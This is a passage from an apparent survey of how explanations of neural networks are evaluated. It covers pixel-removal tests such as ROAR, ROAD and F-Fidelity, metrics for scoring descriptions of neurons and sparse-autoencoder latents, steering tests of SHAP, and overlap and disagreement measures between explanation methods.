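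Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the heatmap explains the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose patch D of the four-patch model shows the road under a bicycle. The original network ignores this patch, but a retrained network could learn to recognise bicycles by the road. Removing A, B and C would then reduce accuracy only slightly, and a correct heatmap would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If accuracy does not fall, the removed pixels may have been irrelevant, or other pixels may have contained the same information.

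Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a further problem: the shape of the hole can reveal the class. If the class is whether an object stands on the left or the right, a good heatmap marks the object, and removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on that side. A retrained network can learn the class from the position of the hole, so its accuracy does not fall and the good heatmap looks bad.

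They describe this with mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. For an altered image x′, a class Y and a mask M that records which pixels are missing,

I(x′; Y) = I(Y; x′ | M) + I(Y; M) − I(Y; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. I(Y; M) is the information in the shape of the removed region. The last term cancels I(Y; M) if the mask is hard to recover from the altered image. When every missing pixel has the same colour, a network can recover the mask almost perfectly, so the last term cancels very little of I(Y; M).

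The leak was large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using only the masks, with no image content, and it reached almost 80% accuracy for one method's masks, compared with 85% for the network trained on full images.

Smoothness may also affect ROAR scores. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that integrated gradients and guided backpropagation scored poorly, with accuracy holding up until 70% of the pixels were removed, while methods with smoother heatmaps scored much better. Blurring the paper's own heatmaps brought their scores level with those of the smoothest competitors. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) argued more generally that blurring a heatmap cannot add information about the network, so the improvement in its ROAR score must come from something else. A defender of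 ROAR could reply that blurring sometimes makes existing information more usable by removing noise. Either way, a method that scores better only because its heatmaps are smoother has not been shown to identify the network's evidence better.

### Filling the holes more realistically

Rong and colleagues proposed to make the holes harder to recognise and called the resulting test Remove and Debias (ROAD). It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

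pixel = 1/6 · (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1/12 · (sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the missing pixel becomes 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, their equations must be solved together. Adding a little random noise then hides the regular pattern that averaging would leave.

The ROAD paper compared eight explanation methods on CIFAR-10, removing pixels once from the top of each ranking and once from the bottom. When a constant colour filled the removed pixels, the two removal orders gave unrelated rankings of the methods (rank correlation −0.01). With ROAD's new filling, the correlation rose to 0.61. Retraining also affected the ranking much less. The correlation between results with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for removal from the top, and from 0.09 to 0.94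 for removal from the bottom. ROAD therefore omits retraining, and evaluating one method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR.

Greater agreement between the two removal orders suggests that ROAD removed a shared source of error, but it does not prove that the new ranking is correct. Perfect agreement is also not always desirable. In the four-patch model, deletion and insertion disagree because of how A and B interact, and changing how the removed patches are filled would not alter that. Rong and colleagues similarly point out that a method may be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

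ROAD also has limits. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) notes that it only works for images, because averaging neighbours makes sense for pixels but not for words. "On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain" found that blurring the heatmaps also improved their ROAD scores in most comparisons.

Inpainting goes further and uses a generative model to paint plausible content into the hole. Rong and colleagues tried one such model in additional experiments but preferred averaging for the main test, because it needs no extra model to train. The cost is more than computing time. A fixed baseline is only one way to define the absence of a feature. Another, as Sarpong and Commey explain, is to average over values that fit the features still present. Inpainting approximates this average, which for a set S of remaining features is

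E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

This is the average model output over all inputs that match the original on S, the set of features that remain. Drawing the removed values independently of S gives the same average only when the features are statistically independent, which the pixels of a photograph are not.

A realistic filling can even restore the evidence that the test was supposed to remove. Suppose patches C and D always occur together in the training images, and the network uses C but not D. If C is removed and D stays visible, a good inpainting model will paint C back in, so the score stays at 3. The score can fall to 2 only if D is removed too, which makes D appear to matter. The altered images look natural, but the result depends on both what the network uses and what the inpainting model can reconstruct.

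### Fine-tuning on incomplete inputs

Researchers can also train the network to handle gaps, instead of making the altered inputs look normal. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did this with the language model RoBERTa by hiding random words while fine-tuning it for each task. Performance did not fall on any of the 16 datasets, and a statistical test confirmed that texts with hidden words were no longer unusual inputs for the model. If developers then deploy this version of the model, the tested network is the same as the deployed one, which avoids ROAR's problem.

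Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, extended the approach to images and time series. They fine-tune a copy of the network on inputs with random gaps that cover up to a share β of the features. During the test they remove a random portion of the features that the heatmap selects, and never more than the same limit allows. For an input with n features, of which the heatmap selects s, the portion removed is

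α = min(α₀, β·n/s)

where α₀ is the portion the researcher would like to remove. For an image of 1,000 pixels with β = 0.1, the limit is 100 pixels. If the heatmap selects 400 pixels and α₀ is 0.5, removing half of them would mean 200, so α drops to 0.25. The score is the average difference between the fine-tuned network's accuracy on full inputs and on these partly emptied ones. Because the gaps during fine-tuning do not depend on any heatmap, their shape cannot leak a method's choices into the network, and one fine-tuned copy serves for every method.

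To check F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues took the heatmaps of an established method and replaced increasing shares of them with noise. Less noise should mean a better heatmap, so the correct ranking is known in advance. The table shows the rank correlation between this ranking and each test's results when the most important features were removed. Its sign is set so that 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal. "Partial removal" uses the same random removal as F-Fidelity, but without fine-tuning.

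| Images and heatmap method | Plain removal | ROAR | Partial removal | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the noisiest heatmaps as the best. F-Fidelity did much better but still made mistakes. In three of the four rows, partial removal alone was perfect, so most of the benefit there came from removing less rather than from fine-tuning. On boiler sensor data, F-Fidelity reached 0.86 when the tests removed the least important features, compared with 0.53 for partial removal and 0.22 for plain removal. On a film review dataset, plain removal alone recovered the correct order.

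The experiment only compares a method with noisier versions of itself, which is easier than comparing two different methods whose heatmaps have different shapes. The fine-tuned copy may also rely on different evidence from the original network, although fine-tuning should change the network less than training from scratch would. Because F-Fidelity removes only a limited number of features, it reveals little about the effect of removing a whole group of redundant ones.

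### Breast scans and the choice of replacement

Transformers offer another way to remove part of an image. They divide the image into patches and combine them through attention, so researchers can exclude a patch from the calculation instead of painting over it. In a 2026 study of breast MRI, Poolpol and colleagues compared this technique, called attention masking, with three kinds of replacement.

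The dataset contained 1,022 scans, each of one breast and labelled as having no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. Poolpol and colleagues used 792 scans for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing, and kept each patient's scans in the same group. They tested seven explanation methods by removing patches in steps of 5% and replacing them with an extreme black, an extreme white or the darkest value in the scan. The extreme black and white values lay outside the range of any test scan.

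The table shows the average area under the deletion curve for three of the methods and a random order. Lower is better.

| Heatmap | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

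With black patches, the best method beat a random order by only 0.009, and the confidence intervals overlapped. HiResCAM scored slightly worse than random. The black patches apparently disrupted the network wherever they were placed, so their order made little difference. With attention masking, the gap between the best methods and random grew to 0.176. Someone who had used only black patches could have concluded that none of the heatmaps contained useful information.

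Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. The evidence is weaker at the top of the table, where Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout swap ranks but differ by no more than 0.01, well within the uncertainty. Insertion with attention masking gave similar results, with scores of 0.637 for Grad-CAM, 0.621 for Gradient Attention Rollout and 0.505 for a random order. The replacement clearly does affect whether the test can distinguish a good heatmap from a random one.

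Attention masking is only a partial solution, because it works only for transformers and a scan with half its patches missing may still be an unusual input for a network trained on complete scans. The study also covers a single network, which classified only 57% of the test scans correctly. For GMAR, one of the weaker methods, it reports a deletion area with attention masking of 0.412 in one table and 0.445 in another.

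The study also found that some comparisons between methods are unfair from the start. Grad-CAM explains the score of a particular class, while a heatmap of the last layer's attention is the same for every class. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over the three classes, its deletion area rose from 0.336, clearly better than the attention heatmap's 0.407, to 0.475, which is clearly worse. Much of Grad-CAM's original lead therefore came from using information about the class being explained.

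## Testing descriptions of neurons and internal features

A heatmap describes one input, so researchers can test it by removing parts of that input. The description of a neuron or latent applies to every input the network might receive, so testing it requires a large collection of inputs, called a probing dataset. Researchers use the description alone to predict which inputs should activate the unit, then compare those predictions with the unit's recorded activations. The probing dataset should exclude the examples used to produce the description, because a description can fit only those examples.

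Suppose a unit detects dogs and counts as active when its activation is above 5. A 1 in the last three columns means that the label applies to the image.

| Image | Activation | "dog" | "animal" | "black poodle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black poodle | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Beagle | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Husky | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Horse | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parrot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
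| Chair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Recall is the share of a unit's activating images that match its label, and precision is the share of label-matching images that activate the unit. The F1 score combines them as 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). Correlation compares the label with the unit's activation values without a cut-off.

| Label | Recall | Precision | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
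| "dog" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| "animal" | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| "black poodle" | 0.33 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

"Animal" fits all three dogs, so its recall is perfect even though it also fits the cat, the horse and the parrot. "Black poodle" has perfect precision despite missing two of the dogs, because the only black poodle activates the unit. Only F1 and correlation clearly rank "dog" first.

In many studies, people look at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly and judge whether the label fits. This measures recall, although the studies don't call it that. It takes little work because nobody has to look at the thousands of other inputs, but it cannot show that a label is too broad. Some papers call the same quantity precision because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept rather than the label as a prediction about the unit.

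### Which metrics notice a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 existing evaluation methods fit one framework. Each method compares a list of activations with a list of concept values. The methods differ in the metric, the probing dataset, the source of the concept values (such as human annotations or another model's predictions) and whether they score whole inputs or smaller pieces, such as pixels or words. Researchers can test the choice of metric by holding the other three fixed.

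Oikarinen and colleagues use two sanity checks that start from a correct label and damage it. The missing labels test deletes each positive mark with a probability of one half, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test marks random additional inputs until the label covers about twice as many, which makes it too broad. The metric's score should fall in both cases. They ran the tests on units from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of the units in every test.

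They also took units with a known function, such as the output neuron for a class, and scored each with correct and incorrect labels. The last column below measures how reliably the correct unit-label pairs scored above the incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. The two columns before it show how often the score fell for real units.

| Metric | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known units |
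|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | See above | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | See above | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | How often label and unit agree | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| AUC | How often an activating input fits the label better than a non-activating one | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| MAD | Average activation where the label applies, minus the average elsewhere | 60% | 99% | 0.70 |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation of ranks | 64% | 49% | 0.09 |
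| F1 and IoU | Overlap of label and activations | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | Precision across all levels of recall | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |
| Cosine similarity | Correlation without subtracting the averages | 99% | 99% | 0.87 |
| Correlation | See above | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |

Of the 18 metrics, only F1, IoU, AUPRC, cosine similarity and correlation passed. Oikarinen and colleagues recommend these five and advise against relying on any of the others alone. They have reservations about cosine similarity, because adding a constant to a unit's activations changes the score.

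Most failures occurred with units that are rarely active. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 images, and a label covers those 10 plus 10 wrong ones. Accuracy is still 99.9%, because the label correctly excludes the other 9,980 images. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, and correlation falls from 1 to 0.71. SAE training is designed to make latents rarely active, so this weakness matters most for SAEs.

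The choice of inputs can make even a good metric unreliable. To save money, many studies calculate the correlation on a "top-and-random" sample, which combines inputs that activate the unit strongly with inputs drawn at random. With 25 inputs of each kind, correlation detected extra labels for only 60% of units. In the example above, 25 random images have about a 2% chance of including any of the 10 wrong ones, so the score would nearly always stay the same. Correcting for the uneven sampling can avoid this bias.

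Generated images cause the opposite problem. A study might generate pictures of dogs, count them as positive, and count an ordinary photo collection as negative. Some of those photos also show dogs, so the concept list is missing labels from the start. Such studies tend to use metrics that tolerate missing labels, such as MAD, and these metrics favour narrow descriptions.

Passing both checks is necessary but does not prove that a metric is good. The results for known units may also not carry over to hidden neurons, since most of the known units come from a network's last layer.

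### Labels written and scored by language models

Millions of latents are too many to label by hand, so a common setup uses one language model to write a label from examples that activate the unit, and another to predict from the label where the unit will be active. *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (OpenAI, 2023) introduced this method. GPT-4 read five text excerpts for each neuron and wrote a description. Given only the description, it then predicted the neuron's activation on every token (a word or part of a word) of other texts. The simulation score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more.

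Later work often uses two scores that take less compute. In detection, the scoring model predicts whether a whole passage activates the latent. In fuzzing, it predicts whether marked tokens in a passage fit the description. For vision models, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) labels neurons automatically by comparing the images that activate each neuron most strongly with candidate labels in the embedding space of CLIP, a model trained on images and captions.

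These scores can distinguish an untrained SAE from a trained one. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), latents of an SAE with random weights scored 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The scores are much worse at distinguishing an untrained transformer from a trained one, as the control by Heap and colleagues showed.

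A scorer may be able to score well without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website of sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents. The passages that activate a latent are 17 tokens long and centred on the strongest activation, which falls on the middle token 91.3% of the time. A rule that ignores the description and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

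Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them. With the marks on non-activating passages placed at random instead, the middle-token rule scored 0.880 and beat the language models in only about half of the runs. But a rule that counts the marks, regardless of position, scored 0.969. A score of 0.84 on these items is therefore weak evidence for a description, although these results do not show that the language models exploited such cues. In the few cases where the middle-token rule was wrong, the language models rarely made the same mistake.

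Chen addresses this by comparing the score with that of the best rule that ignores the description, and with the score for descriptions shuffled among latents. On passages cut at random positions, a commercial model's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations when it received the correct descriptions, and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The correct descriptions clearly helped, although the predictions were still far from accurate.

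Scores for individual latents are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring with different texts, random draws of examples, explainer models and label wordings. They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if each latent keeps its score and about 0 if differences between latents do not persist. For the small language model Pythia-160M, the correlation across new draws of examples was −0.02 for simulation and 0.18 for detection. Across rewordings of the labels, it was 0.86 for simulation but only 0.24 for fuzzing, so fuzzing scores depend heavily on phrasing.

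For simulation on this model, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variation in scores and the type of SAE for less than 7%. Except on fuzzing, the ten best latents in one draw were among the ten best in another hardly more often than expected by chance. Average detection scores, by contrast, varied only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. Picking out particular latents therefore requires repeated draws, even if the averages look stable.

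### Matching latents to human annotations

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared latents directly with human labels for images instead of using written descriptions. They used CUB, a collection of bird photographs with 312 attributes such as "striped breast", and COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. They trained SAEs on the image embeddings of CLIP and another vision model.

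Klotz and colleagues' matching score is the F1 score between an attribute and a group of up to three latents, averaged over attributes. A group counts as active if any of its latents is. A search first picks the latent that best fits the attribute. It then sets aside the images this latent covers, picks the latent that best fits the rest, and stops when F1 no longer improves. Taking the latents with the best individual scores works much worse. For one type of SAE with 256 latents on COCO, groups of ten chosen that way scored 0.08, compared with 0.34 for groups of up to ten chosen by the search. Both figures have an untrained SAE's score subtracted, because a larger dictionary offers more chances of an accidental match.

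A latent can still match an attribute because it responds to something that often appears with it. The four images that most strongly activated the latent matched to "sports ball" all showed tennis, but one contained no visible ball. To separate an attribute from its usual surroundings, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to edit photographs so that only one attribute changed. After checking and filtering, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes in which the edit had removed one kind of object.

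Their targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched latents respond to the edit:

TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

Here Δ_add is the change in how often the latents matched to the added attribute are active, and Δ_rem is the same for the removed attribute. Suppose the edit turns solid breasts into spotted ones in 100 photographs. The "spotted" latents are active in 10 photographs before the edit and 70 after, so Δ_add is 0.6. The "solid" latents go from 80 photographs to 30, so Δ_rem is −0.5. The TAPAScore is then 1.1 out of a possible 2. The COCO edits only remove objects, so their maximum score is 1.

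Klotz and colleagues then checked whether each metric could distinguish trained SAEs from an untrained SAE and from random activations. The table shows the results for CLIP.

| Metric | What it measures | Untrained SAE | Random activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAPAScore | Response to an edited attribute | Falls to near zero | Falls to near zero |
| Matching score | Fit with annotations | Clearly lower | Clearly lower |
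| MS | Similarity of the images that activate a latent | Little change | Little change |
| FMS | How well latents predict attributes | Little change on CUB, but a difference on COCO | Little change on CUB, but a difference on COCO |
| CKNNA | Whether similar images stay close together | Higher than for trained SAEs | Lower |

Only the two metrics that Klotz and colleagues proposed passed on both datasets. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MS and FMS, which were designed for individual latents, not for averages over a whole SAE. CKNNA's failure is more serious, because anyone who used it to choose an SAE would have picked the untrained one.

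The two successful metrics do not always agree. For one common type of SAE on CUB, the matching score rose with dictionary size up to 2,048 latents, while the TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all the SAEs, the two scores were positively correlated on CUB, but on COCO the correlation was near zero or negative. Klotz and colleagues recommend reporting both scores and using dictionaries of moderate size.

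They also checked latents matched to attributes that the edit should not have affected. These switched on or off in 12% of cases on COCO and 21% on CUB. The paper calls these rates low, but the CUB rate is considerable. Errors in the edits may have caused some of these changes, since the paper puts the remaining error rate for the bird images at roughly 10%.

### Changing the unit itself

Editing an image tests only what a latent responds to, which can differ from its effect on the model's output. A unit might respond to an opening bracket and make a closing bracket more likely later. Oikarinen and colleagues designed their framework only for descriptions of what activates a unit, but they consider its effect on the output equally important.

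Researchers test a unit's described effect by adding a chosen amount to its activation (steering) or setting the activation to zero (ablation). If a latent is labeled as promoting praise, ablating it should make praise less likely, and increasing its activation should make praise more likely. Steering can also disturb other concepts.

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used such interventions to test numerical scores instead of text labels. SHAP is a family of methods for calculating or estimating Shapley values. They applied it to the latents of an SAE in the middle of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, while it read sentences from film reviews. The test had three steps:

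1. Train a probe, a small classifier, to read from the latents whether a sentence is positive, and use SHAP to score each latent's contribution to the probe's output.
2. Change one latent in GPT-2 and measure the effect on its score for "wonderful" as the next word minus its score for "awful".
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the SHAP scores and the measured effects.

Xie and Al-Moubayed steered 116 latents one at a time. They compared each result with an unedited SAE reconstruction rather than the original activations, because SAEs do not reproduce activations perfectly. "Importance" compares only the size of the scores and effects, while "direction" also accounts for their signs. An asterisk marks correlations that remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

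| Probe | Source of the scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410* |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Small neural network | Gradient × input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP weakly indicated which latents mattered, but not whether they made GPT-2 favour "wonderful" or "awful". The three attribution methods for the neural network probe agreed with one another much better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

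However, the SHAP scores explain the probe, while the interventions test GPT-2. If GPT-2 chooses its next word using different latents than the probe relies on, SHAP could describe the probe perfectly and still correlate poorly with the intervention results. The low correlations are a reason to be wary of using a probe's attributions to explain the language model, but they do not prove that SHAP misrepresents the probe.

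Small samples made the results unreliable. With steering at every token, SHAP's importance correlation for the linear probe was −0.083 on one random set of 20 latents but 0.241 on all 116. Across ten such sets, no individual correlation remained significant after correction.

For the linear probe, SHAP scores for a single sentence were no better than scores averaged over 2,000 sentences at predicting the importance of active latents. Their importance correlations with the effects of ablation were 0.202 and 0.285, respectively. Across all latents, single-sentence scores seemed far better, at 0.414 compared with −0.269, but many latents with high average scores are inactive in any particular sentence, and ablating an inactive latent has no effect. Single-sentence scores were still better at predicting the direction of the effect, at 0.144 compared with −0.311, mainly because the averaged scores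 tended to give the wrong direction.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also built sentence pairs in which the cause of a change in sentiment was known. They made 100 pairs by deleting a sentence's only sentiment word and another 100 by adding a short clause, such as "it was wonderful", to a neutral sentence. They then checked whether SHAP gave higher scores to latents whose activation had changed than to randomly chosen ones. It did so 79% of the time for additions but only 52% for deletions, compared with 50% for guessing. They explain the deletion result by saying that a deletion changes many latents slightly. The position of the edit may also matter, because the added clause always comes at the end of the sentence, where they read the activations, while a deleted word can be anywhere.

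## Measuring overlap

Explainability papers use the word "overlap" for three different comparisons, and a high value is not good news in all of them.

| What researchers compare | Common measures | Desirable value |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation with a human annotation | IoU, pointing game | High, if the model really uses the annotated object |
| Two methods' explanations of one prediction | Top-k agreement, rank correlation | High, if both methods calculate the same quantity |
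| The parts of one explanation with each other | Shared area, cosine similarity, redundancy | Usually low |

### Overlap with human annotations

Many image datasets include masks or boxes that people drew around the objects. To compare a heatmap with such a mask, researchers keep only the heatmap's highest-scoring pixels, which form a second mask. They then calculate the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two masks share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose the heatmap's mask has 20 pixels, the object's mask has 30, and they share 10. Together they cover 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 pixels, so the IoU is 10/40 = 0.25.

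A mismatch in size lowers the IoU just as a mismatch in position does. A heatmap mask of 10 pixels that lies entirely inside a 40-pixel object scores only 0.25. The IoU therefore depends on how many pixels the researcher keeps in the mask.

The pointing game does not need such a cut-off. It checks only whether the heatmap's highest pixel lies inside the annotated box, and the score is the share of images where it does.

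An annotation records where an object is, not what the network relied on. A program that ignored the network and outlined the main object in every photograph would have an IoU close to 1. Sarpong and Commey therefore warn that these measures conflate plausibility with faithfulness. They add that, for text, methods that score well on removal tests often fail to pick out the words people marked as evidence.

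Low overlap is just as ambiguous. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) cites a 2022 benchmark of chest X-rays on which all seven heatmap methods were significantly worse than radiologists at locating disease. This is a good reason not to use those heatmaps for that purpose, but it doesn't show whether the heatmaps misrepresented the networks or the networks relied on something other than the abnormality.

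Overlap can measure faithfulness when there is independent evidence of what the model uses. For example, researchers changed the horse classifier's predictions by removing or adding the source tag it relied on, so a faithful heatmap for that classifier should cover the tag. But the classifier may also have used the horse, so a heatmap that marks both could be right despite a lower IoU with the tag.

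### Matching units to labelled concepts

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used IoU to label the units of image networks. They assembled Broden, a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them at the level of single pixels. A convolutional unit has an activation map for each image, which is a coarse grid with one activation per location. The method labels a unit in four steps:

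1. Run the network on all the images and find the level that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the concept masks and mark the pixels that reach this level.
3. For each of 1,197 concepts, add up the pixels that the marks and the concept's mask share across the dataset, and divide by the number they cover together.
4. Give the unit the concept with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector of that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

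Here the annotation is a candidate description of the unit, so a high IoU is evidence that the description is accurate and not merely plausible.

The method can only find concepts that someone has labelled. Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit scores poorly if it responds to something missing from Broden, and *CoSy* (2024) makes the same criticism. Without the cut-off in the last step, every unit would get a label, however poor its best match. Chormai and colleagues omitted the cut-off when they used Network Dissection to build subspaces for comparison with their own method, so some of those subspaces may contain poorly matched units.

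Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early image network, to recognise places, then asked people whether the labels fitted its units. The raters accepted 71% of the labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% for labels that people had written. The raters saw only the 15 image regions that activated each unit most strongly, so they could not detect labels that were too broad.

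A control experiment gives stronger support. Bau and colleagues rotated the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer onto random new axes, so each new unit was a mixture of the old ones. The number of different concepts that had a detector unit fell by 80%. The rotation destroyed no information, since it can be reversed exactly, as in DRSA. IoU can therefore distinguish the network's own units from random mixtures of them.

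### Agreement between methods

Researchers also compare the heatmaps that two methods produce for the same prediction. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on one prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Nearly all thought that scores were not comparable across methods, so they looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign.

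Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The simplest is feature agreement, the share of the k most important features that two explanations have in common:

feature agreement = |top-k of E₁ ∩ top-k of E₂| / k

Suppose two methods explain why a bank's model approved a loan. The signs show whether each feature counted for or against approval.

| Rank | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
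| 1 | Income (+) | Income (+) |
| 2 | Debt (−) | Savings (+) |
| 3 | Age (+) | Age (−) |
| 4 | Savings (+) | Postcode (+) |

Income, age and savings appear in both lists, so feature agreement is 3/4. Rank agreement also requires the same position, which leaves income and age, or 2/4. Sign agreement requires the same sign instead, which leaves income and savings, also 2/4. Only income has both the same position and the same sign, so signed rank agreement is 1/4. The other two measures, rank correlation and the share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order, compare the order of features beyond the top k.

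Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to six explanation methods and eight models on four datasets, and found frequent disagreement. According to Sarpong and Commey, the median rank correlation was below 0.5. In a separate survey, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of responses, they relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict.

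In 2026, Sarpong and Commey disputed the common view that such results are a sign that something is wrong with the methods. They argued that the most commonly reported disagreements are between methods that calculate different quantities, such as the plain gradient and an estimate of Shapley values, so "it would be strange if they agreed". They consider disagreement informative about the model only to the extent that the methods share a baseline, a definition of an absent feature and a way of altering the input.

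The four-patch model supports this reply. Its Shapley and single-removal heatmaps, (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0), are both correct, but their rank correlation is only 0.33.

Features that carry the same information cause similar conflicts. Suppose a dataset lists temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Both columns get a high score if the metric measures how well each predicts the output by itself, but zero if it measures what each adds to the other. In *MCIR*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose a score of the second kind and accept that other methods may rank the features differently. Even valid versions of Shapley values can differ in how they divide the credit between such features.

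Disagreement can also arise within one method. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, stresses that changing a method's settings can change its heatmap. Sarpong and Commey cite a case in which switching integrated gradients from a zero baseline to an average one reversed the sign of most feature attributions.

They suggest that before reporting a disagreement, researchers should first confirm that both methods explain the same output and use the same features, then compare baselines and definitions of absence, and finally measure how far each method's estimates are from a more precise calculation. A disagreement that remains after these checks is real. This advice is sound, but practitioners still have to decide which quantity answers their question.

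High agreement between explanations is weak evidence that they are correct, because they can be "jointly wrong", as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* warns. Some methods agree because they perform the same calculation in different forms. For example, one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, is identical to multiplying the gradient by the input in certain simple networks, so agreement between the two methods there adds no evidence. Developers can also train for agreement, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes, but agreement is then no longer an independent check.

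### Overlap between the parts of one explanation

When an explanation has several parts, such as the court, outfits, faces and ball in the basketball example, they should usually overlap little. The most direct check is to measure how much area the parts' heatmaps share. Researchers can calculate the IoU for each pair of parts, or scale each heatmap to a total of 1 and add up the smaller of the two values at every pixel. For the heatmaps (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5), this sum is 0.5.

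Different concepts can occupy the same pixels. In Broden, a black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". Three components for these concepts could overlap heavily in a picture of the cat and still be distinct.

Another approach compares concepts inside the network, where each has a direction in a layer's activations. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) worked with concept activation vectors, which point from the activations of images without a concept towards those of images with it. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles (orthogonal) and −1 if they are opposite. The orthogonality score of concept i is

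Oᵢ = 1 − average of |cos(cᵢ, cⱼ)| over all other concepts j

Suppose the direction for "beard" has a cosine similarity of 0.7 with "mustache", −0.4 with "makeup" and 0.1 with "hat". The average absolute value is 0.4, so the score is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A score of 1 means that the direction is orthogonal to all the others.

Directions learned separately often overlap because the concepts occur together in the training images. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, the directions for "smiling" and "high cheekbones" were very similar. Erogullari and colleagues therefore trained all the directions together with an added penalty:

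L = L_CAV + α · ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

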